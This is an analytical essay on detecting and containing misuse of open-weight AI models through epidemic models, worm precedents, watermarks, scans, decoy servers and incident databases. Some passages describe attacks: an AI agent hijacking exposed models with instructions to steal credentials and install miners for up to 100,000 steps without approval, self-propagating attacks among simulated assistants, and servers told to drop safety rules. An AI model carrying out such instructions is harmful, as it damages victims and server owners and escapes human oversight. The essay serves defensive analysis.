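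Derivative models spread very unevenly. Suppose someone uploads a modified model and 1,000 people download it. If none of them share it, the spread ends without any response. If one in 500 uploads a copy that attracts another 1,000 downloads, and the rest share nothing, each downloader causes two new downloads on average, so R0 is 2 and the limit for θ is one half. A hosting site could then stop the growth by finding every upload and removing it before it reached half the downloads it would otherwise get.

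Infectious diseases can spread almost as unevenly. Biggerstaff and colleagues cite a study from Shenzhen in which 8.9% of COVID-19 cases caused 80% of infections. This unevenness helps responders who can identify the main sources. Fraser and colleagues note that isolating a few superspreaders early would have dramatically changed the SARS epidemic. But when spread is this uneven, an average R is little help in predicting the effect of one missed upload.

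Thompson, Bansal and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "under control," including eliminating a disease from an area, holding R below 1, and keeping severe cases below a chosen level. A widely downloaded model cannot be eliminated, because takedowns leave existing copies in place. Holding R below 1 is possible in principle for a derivative model that spreads through a few websites. For most other misuse, the only realistic aim is to keep harm below an acceptable level, which somebody has to choose.

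### An attempt to measure R among AI agents

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate R0 for AI capabilities on Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. These agents are programs that can post by themselves but may also be following their owners' private instructions. The researchers searched about 371,000 posts by 47,000 agents, from the network's first 12 days in early 2026, for mentions of 47 capabilities. Seven were risky, including software exploits and prompt injection, which means tricking an agent into ignoring its instructions. The estimated R0 was 1.26 for risky capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones such as programming in Python, and 3.53 for dual-use ones such as trading.

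These numbers measure talk about capabilities, not their use. An agent may mention exploits it can't carry out and never mention ones it can. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat exposure as a precondition for adoption.

Their formula, R0 = 1/(1 − f), also gives a result above 1 whenever f is above zero, even if every agent came up with the idea by itself. Here f is the number of agents that had mentioned a capability in the category, divided by the number that had mentioned any capability. When they divided by all agents on the network instead, the estimates fell to between 1.09 and 1.39.

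To check whether the agents had influenced each other, the researchers shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times and compared the results with the real order. The real timing was unlikely to be due to chance for benign and dual-use capabilities, but it could easily have been for risky ones (p = 0.993). Even a clear pattern would not have proved that the agents had influenced each other, because many owners might have given their agents similar instructions at about the same time.

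The study also concludes that the spread resists suppression, because R0 stayed above 1 in every scenario with reduced transmission. But under the study's own rule, R0 falls in proportion to transmission, so a 30% reduction would lower R0 for the risky capabilities from 1.26 to 0.88. The published figure of 2.01 for dual-use capabilities after a 30% reduction matches the result of reducing f by 30% in the formula, which can never produce a number below 1. So the study gives little reason to think that risky capabilities spread contagiously among agents, or that a response could not stop them if they did.

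There is better evidence that attacks can spread between AI systems in a simulation. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), self-propagating attacks reached 60–80% of the AI assistants in the larger simulated environments. But this doesn't show how fast people adopt a harmful use of an open-weight model.

### Misuse that does not spread

Much misuse may not spread from person to person. Thousands of people can download the same popular model and independently decide to misuse it in the same way. The harm before the response is then the rate of harm multiplied by the delay. If 10 offenders each harm two people a day, there are 820 victims after 41 days. Responding 10 days sooner would spare 200 of them.

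If the same offenders recruited others and their number doubled every 10 days, there would be about 4,700 victims by day 41. Responding 10 days sooner would spare about 2,500 of them, so a faster response prevents far more harm when misuse spreads.

Against independent misuse, the quality of the response can matter more than its speed. If a response stops 90% of the harm in the first example, two people a day still become victims. That is 730 over the following year, almost as many as during the whole delay. Stopping one offender also has no effect on the others, so there is no threshold at which the misuse dies out. Responders need measures that protect all potential victims or discourage all potential offenders, and they have to keep them in place.

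Contagion can be hard to tell apart from independent misuse, because a new release or a news story could also cause a sudden rise in independent cases. Links between the cases, such as the same modified file, similar wording or membership of the same forum, would be better evidence of contagion than the rise alone. An agency that mistook independent misuse for contagion would waste time looking for a source that did not exist.

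The models are least useful for a single catastrophic act, such as a mass-casualty attack. If most of the harm happens in the first case, R, θ and the backlog hardly matter. Recognizing the attack in one day instead of seven may help responders treat survivors or prevent a second attack, but to prevent the first they would have to find the attacker while he was still preparing. If he releases a contagious pathogen, the speed of the health response matters a great deal, but by then officials are trying to contain the disease, and nothing they do about the AI model will help.

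### How fast responders had to be against computer worms

The nearest digital precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. On July 19, 2001, a worm called Code-Red began exploiting a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Most of them remained unpatched for 16 days, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks.

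Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) asked in *Internet Quarantine* how quickly a defense would have had to react. They simulated a similar worm spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers. Each infected computer tried to infect 10 random internet addresses per second and never recovered during the simulation. The reaction time covered everything from detecting the infection to activating the defense. They counted a defense as completely effective if, in 95% of the simulated outbreaks, it held infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

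The study compared two defenses against the worm. Blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, because otherwise the infected computer would infect another first. Content filtering, which blocks traffic containing the worm's recognizable code from any computer, could take up to two hours, because defenders could use information from the first infection to stop all later ones.

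A faster worm left much less time. At 1,000 attempts per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not react fast enough and that defenders would have to automate both detection and response.

These times assumed that every network took part. When only some did, the worm went around them. With a two-hour reaction and filters at 75% of customer networks, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers held infections below 5%, because most traffic passed through those providers. But against a worm that made 100 attempts per second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

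People share models much more slowly than Code-Red spread, so responders may have days to act when network operators had only minutes. The comparison between the defenses is therefore more useful than the times. Removing one account or upload at a time resembles blacklisting, and fails if new copies appear faster than moderators can find them. Automatically recognizing every copy of a known harmful file on a site is closer to content filtering. If a few popular hosting sites refuse to cooperate, faster removal elsewhere may achieve very little.

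Worms also prompted a proposal that would be hard to apply to open-weight models. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes a plan by Scott Charney of Microsoft for internet providers to cut off infected computers, clean them and let them back online. Most owners of an infected computer would be glad to have it cleaned, but someone who deliberately downloaded a harmful model wants to keep it and can run it offline.

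### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

People with an infection usually stop spreading it when they recover or die, but a copy of a model does not expire. Someone who has a harmful model today could share it again in three years, after the responders have moved on. The generation time, meaning the time between receiving the model and passing it on, therefore has no natural upper limit, and a period without new cases does not show that the spread is over. The spread may end in practice only when the model is obsolete, though its successor may be more capable.

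Attackers also adapt on purpose. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues mention new COVID-19 variants that made treatments less effective, but those variants arose from random mutations, and an attacker can read the moderation policy. If a site blocks a file by its exact contents, an attacker can change a few weights and upload it again. Moore and colleagues noted the same weakness in their content filters. A worm that kept changing its code could require a new filter for each infected machine, which would make content filtering no better than blacklisting. In the earlier example with an early share of 20%, R would rise from 0.84 to 1.56 if attackers learned to evade a third of the response. Responders therefore have to keep checking how well their measures work.

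Patches are the main advantage defenders have over doctors facing a new virus. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, the fix works like a vaccine, making each customer who installs it immune to attacks through that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses. Boumans (2021), in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, gives the standard result that a disease cannot spread if more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, or two thirds if R0 is 3.

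This threshold applies fairly well to worms, because each machine that a worm infects also spreads it. It does not carry over directly to AI misuse, because the people who pass on a harmful model are usually not its victims. Patching victims' computers makes the model less useful to offenders, but they can still share it and search for unpatched targets, whereas a virus reaches people through whatever contacts they happen to have. Organizations often have long patch backlogs, so offenders may find many such targets. Some harms, such as fake nude images, also don't depend on a software flaw that could be patched.

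R can vary for the same model. Boumans stresses that even a virus's R depends on laws, habits and social norms. The same derivative model might spread quickly in a forum where users admire it and hardly at all elsewhere. A public warning could protect potential victims but also advertise the model to offenders. An estimate of R from one community or month may therefore be wrong for another.

Countries differ as well. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues warn that uncontrolled spread of a disease in one region can cause a resurgence in others. A government can restrict travelers during an epidemic, but it has little control over a file on a foreign server. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest between countries, partly because the models spread across borders.

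The most serious practical problem is the lack of data. Fraser and colleagues say that officials can estimate R0 and θ by tracing the first few hundred patients of a new disease. Even how far open-weight models have spread is hard to establish, as Casper and colleagues note, and nobody records who got a harmful method from whom. Researchers can easily fill this gap with precise-looking numbers. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), for example, gives an R0 of 2.62 for the contamination of training data with AI-generated text, but states that this figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement.

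We can't yet use the formulas to determine whether a particular harm is containable. But they do give conditions that must hold for a delayed response to work, and we can check some of these without knowing R exactly. For example, if a model reaches nearly all its users before anyone notices the misuse, containment has failed for any plausible R0.

### Conditions under which the strategy fails

For a given kind of misuse, monitor-and-respond fails if any of these conditions holds:

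1. **Late recognition:** The misuse outgrows the available response before anyone able to raise the alarm recognizes it.
2. **Early spread:** More than 1/R0 of the spread happens before responders can act on a case.
3. **Weak response:** Responders can act in time, but gaps in coverage or adaptation by attackers leave R above 1.
4. **Insufficient capacity:** New cases keep arriving faster than responders can close them.
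5. **Persistent harm:** People who already have the model, or who misuse it independently, continue to cause unacceptable harm, and no patch or other measure protects their targets.
6. **Immediate catastrophe:** A single act does most of the damage before anyone can respond.

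## Signals that reveal misuse of a downloaded model

Nobody keeps logs for a model on a private computer, so detecting misuse there depends on indirect evidence, such as a listing on a hosting site, a mark in an image or a complaint from a victim.

The methods for collecting this evidence are immature, and some developers of open-weight models admit it. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework calls monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped." Casper and colleagues describe the whole field of open-weight risk management as nascent.

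The table shows when each kind of evidence could have appeared in the hypothetical phishing campaign. The criminal started using his modified model on day 0 and sent the first emails on day 5, and a security team recognized the campaign on day 33.

| Source of evidence | Who sees it | Earliest signal in the phishing case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | The platform, and researchers who study its listings | Before day 0, when he downloads the original model | Whatever he does with his copy |
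| Marks and tests of descent | Developers, platforms, forensic examiners | Day 5 if the emails carry a readable mark; day 120 for tests that need his model file | Unmarked or heavily modified models |
| Scans and decoy servers | Security companies | None, because he uses his own computer | Private machines |
| Abuse of closed models | The providers of those models | Whenever someone else tries a similar scam on a closed model | Offenders who avoid closed models |
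| Victims, threat intelligence, police | Targets, security analysts, investigators | Day 5 in principle, day 33 in practice | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

### Hosting platforms

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines how regulators could track models that people use to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. Hosting platforms record how often people download a model, which base model its maker says it came from, and any example images the maker uploads. This information is available as soon as someone publishes a model, possibly before it has harmed anyone. A study the paper cites used it to find about 35,000 model variants on public platforms that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. Many such variants are small add-on files called LoRAs, which people can train on a home computer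 with a few pictures.

Download counts are a poor measure of misuse, though. One person may download the same model many times, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of customers. Descriptions can also mislead, because an uploader can name the wrong base model or leave out what the model is for. Many tools that people use to make nude images aren't labeled for that use. All of these signals disappear when a model moves to a file-sharing site or a private chat. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, so they know who received the first copy but not what that person did with it.

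A platform can also examine the add-on file itself. In one method, it attaches the add-on to an image model, feeds random noise through the model, and records the model's internal activity. A classifier then compares this activity with patterns from add-ons already known to produce child abuse imagery. The model doesn't have to produce an image, so the platform can screen uploads without creating illegal material.

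This method recognizes a category of image but does not identify particular victims. If a woman suspects that someone built a model to make nude images of her, the obvious way to check is to generate some, which would repeat the abuse. Researchers also don't know how well such screening works on real material, because the law mostly prevents them from testing it. England and Wales created a legal defense for approved testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation.

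Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find models that violate their policies, and that thousands of new models may arrive each day. Even perfect screening would not have caught the phishing criminal, because he never uploaded his modified model.

### Marks in outputs and weights

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies the source of a text, an image or a model. To mark text, the software that runs a model can slightly favor certain words according to a secret rule. Someone who knows the rule can then count those words and calculate how likely that count would be in unmarked text.

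Suppose the rule covers half of all words, but 70% of the words in a marked text. By chance, an unmarked text of 100 words would reach at least 70% about once in 25,000 times, and one of 20 words about once in 17. A mark like this could identify a long article fairly reliably, but would be nearly useless for a one-line phishing email.

A mark that depends on the software is of little help with an open-weight model, because the user chooses the software. The developer has to build the mark into the weights. One way is to train the model to respond distinctively to certain inputs, such as always giving its name and version when asked who it is. Another is to add a faint pattern across the parameters, which an examiner with the file can test for statistically.

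If police find a marked image on a suspect's computer, the mark and other clues may help show in court that the suspect made the image and did not just download it. The developer can look for marked images that people post online, but it can't see images that stay private.

### Tests of descent

Investigators can sometimes identify a model's parent even if the model carries no mark. Models trained independently start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's weights. Researchers have used this difference to test statistically whether two models are related, and have reconstructed family trees from the weights alone. If many abusive models descend from the same parent, a platform would know to deal with that parent first.

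Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on a platform the size of Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. If 1,000 models arrive in a day, comparing each with 200 popular base models takes 200,000 tests, while comparing each with a million earlier uploads takes a billion. Testing against only the popular models would show that a new model descends from one of them, but not which intermediate version its maker started from.

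Most existing tests are designed for models derived from a single original. They don't handle models merged from several others, and most can't trace a model trained to imitate another's answers, because its weights may have nothing in common with the original's. People who hide a model's origin are even harder to catch.

### How reliable marks and tests are after modification

No general figure exists for how often a watermark, or a test of whether one model derives from another, still works after someone has modified the model. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks on generated content can become undetectable after common modifications to the model, including ordinary fine-tuning. Some watermarks in the weights hold up much better but remain vulnerable to determined tampering. No standard benchmark compares them under realistic combinations of changes. Mai and colleagues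 found mixed evidence on whether image watermarks survive fine-tuning, and say that nobody has studied the reliability of model fingerprints at scale.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them. A forged watermark could lead investigators to blame a developer whose model played no part in the harm, so they should treat a watermark as one piece of evidence among several.

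The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) is more optimistic about these methods. The institute, a government research body, compares them to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It expects the main barrier to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them. That seems right for careless offenders, who would leave the marks intact for platforms to detect. But the technical problems that Casper and colleagues describe would still limit detection of careful offenders, even if every platform took part.

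Developers have shown little sign of adopting these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and of several image and video generators that people use for deepfakes. They found no mention of marks or tests of descent as a safety measure. Some developers may use them without saying so, but platforms and the police can't use a mark that only its developer knows about.

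### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run open-weight models leave them accessible to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running models, accepts requests only from the user's own computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, usually without a password. Security companies can then find the server by scanning internet addresses and request a list of its models.

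The number of exposed servers that scans find depends heavily on how the scans are done. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026) reports that a joint project with the scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while 13% accounted for about three quarters of all sightings. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on November 10. In September, Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind a login, according to Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026).

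The first of these figures counts every server seen in almost ten months, and the others cover different software or a single scan, so the figures do not show a decline. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that Censys itself found a rise of more than 60% in exposed AI tools over nine months.

A scan can reveal which models a server offers and sometimes its owner's standing instructions to them, but not what people ask them. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with a standard set of instructions to drop all safety rules. Their owners may have been criminals, novelists or researchers. Rapid7 found signs of outside access, such as models that strangers had added, on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined. These signs are evidence of trespassing, but the strangers may have done nothing else.

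It is also hard to know whom to contact about a suspicious server. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16–19% of the servers it studied, depending on the method. Many others were on home connections, where no cloud company can switch the server off.

### Decoys and the hijacking agent

Security companies learn more by setting up a decoy, a fake server that looks open and records everything strangers send it. This lets them monitor users as a closed provider can, but only those who try to steal someone else's model.

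*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an unusually capable attack that Symantec caught with a decoy in the summer of 2026. The attackers had built an AI agent that looks for unprotected models and uses them to plan and run break-ins. They mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, which told the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous.

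Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so it could not show how many real servers the agent had taken over. The agent can also use commercial models through stolen access keys, so this was partly an attack on closed models.

Other companies had seen similar attacks months before the October report. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent Hijacking Exposed AI Backends to Power Offensive Operations* describes three operators that the company's decoys caught between March and May, two of whom were running automated hacking tools. On June 12, Sysdig, another security company, observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct a hacking tool.

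Decoys can attract attackers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 700, ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. About three quarters of all requests just checked which models and software versions were available. Analysts had to find the few serious attacks among these requests.

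### Abuse of closed models as a proxy

A provider that sees a new scam on its closed model can warn others that people may be trying the same thing with downloaded models. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend this kind of inference, along with monitoring derivative models on public sites and sharing early warnings between organizations. They accept that developers still can't see how their models are actually used, but think the approach can reveal new types of misuse.

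Misuse of closed models can serve as a proxy for misuse of downloaded ones. This signal can be detailed and can come within hours of the first attempt, because the provider sees requests as they arrive. In February 2026, Google described how attackers had tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which they could use to train their own models. But the example also shows the proxy's weakness, because someone who has already downloaded a model has much less need to extract its abilities through questions. Other kinds of misuse may be common on downloaded models and rare on closed ones, because closed models refuse to help.

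Enforcement makes the comparison less reliable because banned users can move to open-weight models, so a fall in abuse on closed services is weak evidence of a fall elsewhere. Suppose a provider bans 100 scammers and 60 of them switch to open-weight models. Abuse on the provider's service falls to zero, but the number of active scammers falls by only 40%. The hijacking agent suggests that some offenders already plan around account bans, which they can avoid by using a stranger's server. A new scam on closed services is still a useful warning.

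A developer could get a better proxy by offering the same model through its own service before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, giving access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and releasing the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Such a trial can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans, but it won't reveal much about offenders who wait for the download.

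### Victims, analysts and police

Threat intelligence analysts study attackers by reading their forums and examining their tools and infrastructure. Researchers have used similar methods to map the hosting and payment services behind websites that undress people in photos. A 4chan study cited by Mai and colleagues found that 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Schools and employers could use this kind of finding to work out who needs help. The study was possible only because the offenders talked in public, and by then the misuse was well under way.

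Victims may be the first to see the harm, but they rarely know which model caused it, because people who share AI-generated images seldom explain how they made them. A student may never find out that a classmate made a fake nude image of them and kept it private. A phishing victim may notice nothing until the attacker uses the stolen password.

Someone also has to receive reports of misuse. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they become aware of it. Mai and colleagues point out that AI misuse in general has no equivalent of the centers that coordinate reports of software flaws. Incident databases record some cases but have gaps.

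Police usually get involved last but can learn the most, because a seized computer may contain the model, the prompts and the results. Sometimes it contains only an image generator, and investigators have to show that the owner intended to use the generator for abuse. Mai and colleagues found no earlier prosecutions for such generators in England and Wales or the United States that could serve as a guide. The generator may also consist of several parts that are harmless on their own.

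Investigators could try to test whether someone trained the model on known abuse images. These tests work better on small add-ons trained on a few pictures than on large models. But a court would need high confidence with very few false alarms, which existing tests do not consistently provide.

### Why most alarms would be false

When misuse is rare, even a detector that is seldom wrong produces mostly false alarms. The 175,108 servers in the SentinelLABS study give an idea of the numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 201 servers with safety rules switched off are the only ones that people misuse. A detector flags 95% of misused servers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

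- correct alarms: 201 × 0.95 ≈ 191
- false alarms: 174,907 × 0.01 ≈ 1,749

Only 191 of the 1,940 alarms, or about 10%, are correct. If each alarm takes half a day to check, an agency would need about 970 working days, or more than four years of one person's time, to find those 191 servers, and it would still miss 10 others.

The general formula uses the share of cases that are misuse (p), the share of misuse that the detector flags (s) and the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags (f):

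share of alarms that are correct = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If ten times as many servers were misused, 52% of the alarms would be correct with the same detector. If an agency tested its detector on a sample of half misused and half innocent servers, 99% of the alarms would be correct, but that share might be much lower when the agency used the detector on real servers.

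A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more misuse. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent servers but caught 60% of the misused ones, 41% of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss 80 misused servers instead of 10. That many misses might be acceptable for spam but not for work on a biological weapon.

Combining different kinds of evidence works better. If a second test with the same accuracy checked all 1,940 alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would leave about 199 alarms, of which 181 would be correct. But two tests that look for missing safety rules would flag the same novelists. A suspicious configuration would be much stronger evidence when combined with a victim's report or a request caught by a decoy.

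### What wider monitoring would cost in privacy

False alarms also harm the people who are wrongly flagged. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, so if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those downloads, it would raise more than 30,000 false alarms a month for that model alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary use.

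Some of these methods intrude on privacy much more than others. Decoys intrude very little, because few people other than security researchers have a good reason to send requests to a stranger's server. Platform screening examines files that people have chosen to publish. Identity checks before every download intrude more, because they record everyone who wanted a model. Offenders can also avoid these checks by getting a copy from someone else.

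Reading users' prompts would reveal the most about misuse, but it would also expose the confidential data that many users chose open-weight models to protect. On personal computers, it would require monitoring software that a criminal could avoid by using another machine, so most of the people monitored would be innocent.

The case for closer monitoring is strongest for the largest models on rented computers, because few people can run these models at home and the hosting company already has a contract with the customer. The company could start with billing records and model names, and read prompts only when separate evidence points to a serious crime.

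## Estimating misuse from incident reports

A decoy server or a victim's complaint can reveal a single case of misuse, but officials have to count cases over time to find out whether that kind of misuse is becoming more common. For most AI harms, the only public counts come from databases built on news reports.

Two of the best-known collections of AI incident reports are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. Part of the gap comes from how they collect and group reports. The OECD monitor collects and sorts news automatically, and articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries.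 The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, most of them from 123 named people, and its editors group reports of the same event.

### What a count mixes together

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things at once:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Epidemiologists call the amount of use "exposure". Suppose a million people use an image tool in its first year, one person is harmed for every 10,000 users, and a tenth of the cases reach a database. That makes 100 victims and 10 reports. In the second year the tool has three million users but harms only one person per 20,000, and journalists have become interested, so a fifth of the cases reach the database. Now there are 150 victims and 30 reports. Reports have tripled, while the number of victims has grown by half and the harm per user has halved.

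A case must get through six stages to enter an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases survived each stage, only one in 64 would get in. Mengesha and colleagues expect dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims to get through most often. Slow or diffuse harms mostly don't get through, and governments may keep terrorism cases quiet for security reasons.

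Misuse is often hard to trace to an open-weight model, because a phishing email, for example, rarely shows what wrote it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also tells editors not to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. This rule is sensible, but it means many entries can't show whether the model was open or closed. The guide also classes studies of a general pattern as "issues" rather than incidents unless they identify particular events. The study that found about 35,000 model variants for making sexual images of individuals would therefore probably not add to the incident count.

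*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems than incident databases hold. With a downloaded model, however, the deployer who could collect that data may be the person misusing the model.

### How epidemiologists correct such counts

Health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies some of their methods to the AI Incident Database.

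Nowcasting estimates the total number of recent incidents, including those that nobody has reported yet. If 40% of the incidents that reach a database usually do so within a month, and the database holds four from the latest month, the estimate for that month is ten. The method assumes that reporting delays haven't changed, and it can't account for incidents that will never reach the database.

Dividing by exposure turns a count into a rate, such as crashes per million miles. Without this step, a safer product with many more users can look more dangerous.

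To adjust for media attention, analysts estimate how much of the change in incident counts follows a measure of public interest, such as Google searches, and subtract it. Media coverage can lead to more coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "now a default business model", and the Guardian reported this four days later as the finding of a study. But adjusting for attention can remove a real increase in incidents, because people search for deepfakes more when there are more of them.

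Finally, an algorithm can search for breaks, which are dates when the average level of the series changes. It divides the series into stretches and applies a penalty for each additional stretch. The analyst chooses the penalty, and a lower penalty produces more breaks.

Abraham and colleagues wanted to use the corrected series to place each type of harm in one of six phases:

| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
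|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | None on record, perhaps because nobody has noticed any |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, and very few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Steady at a high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing, but less often and less severely |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent and mild, with working controls |

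Each phase is meant to suggest a response, from watching for early signs to audits and sustained enforcement. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a control stops working.

### Checking the method on self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers could therefore compare the database with figures close to the truth.

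The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late reports account for much of that mean, since the researchers' fitted curve for the delays implies a median of about 17 days.

The monthly counts in the database had almost no relation to the number of collisions that companies reported. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean the two series moved together perfectly. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

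The phases did not match either. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. (The study says that it compared 85 months, although the dates it gives cover only 74.)

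A news-based count can be badly misleading. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none, but the risk measure from the incident database rose slightly because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

Adjusting for mileage made the incident counts somewhat more informative. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. This rate fell over time while the raw counts stayed flat, which suggests that growing use had hidden an improvement. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

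The researchers then read the reports themselves and, using what they knew of the industry, identified Cruise's arrival on California's roads in June 2022 and its departure in October 2023 as turning points. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who read the reports find boundaries that statistical methods miss, and that their framework should structure expert judgment, not replace it. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The nearest breaks in the collision reports came six months before the first date and two months before the second, and the researchers did not test whether an independent panel would choose the same dates without seeing the collision data.

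### Deepfakes and the missing recall

Deepfakes resemble the misuse of open-weight models more closely because anonymous people make them with software that anyone can download. The study covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used GitHub stars as a proxy for exposure. GitHub is a site for sharing software, and its users give stars to projects they like. The researchers added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, halving each star's weight every two years.

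Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The algorithm detected the important break in the adjusted series a year earlier, in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its whole-period mean, and the study found no recovery.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference between self-driving cars and deepfake tools to who controls the technology. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, Uber suspended its tests, federal investigators opened a case and several states tightened their rules. A few companies ran identifiable fleets under government permits, so regulators knew whom to contact. By the time anyone tried to govern deepfake tools, users had copied them thousands of times, and no company or agency could recall them.

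The researchers also compared the adjusted risk in the three months before and after 22 policy events. The risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002). It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The researchers conclude that a measure can work if it reaches a platform that many offenders depend on, but that broad frameworks cannot reach anonymous users. Similarly, in the simulations of computer worms, filters at a few large internet providers achieved more than filters at most customer networks.

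### How well the deepfake findings hold up

The two face-swapping tools that the study links to the March 2022 break, roop and FaceFusion, were released more than a year after it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Roop* and Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion*, which reproduce the tools' GitHub records, roop's repository dates from May 28, 2023 (14 months after the break), and FaceFusion's from August 17, 2023 (17 months after). An appendix to the study also credits roop with a viral surge in 2023.

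The date of the break also changes with the researchers' settings. In their checks, it falls in September 2021 or February 2022. When they let the algorithm divide the series into five periods instead of three, the adjusted risk stays at or below its early level until the end of 2022 and jumps in January 2023. The raw counts rose then too, so the corrections may not have revealed anything sooner. Even if March 2022 is correct, the algorithm used data up to September 2025 to find it, and an official who ran it in March 2022 would have seen nothing unusual.

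Another problem is that the adjusted series would mostly miss steadily growing harm. It measures the gap between the actual number of incidents and the number a statistical model predicts, and the prediction already includes a trend that can accelerate over time. A value above zero means there were more incidents than predicted, which doesn't necessarily mean that harm per use was high.

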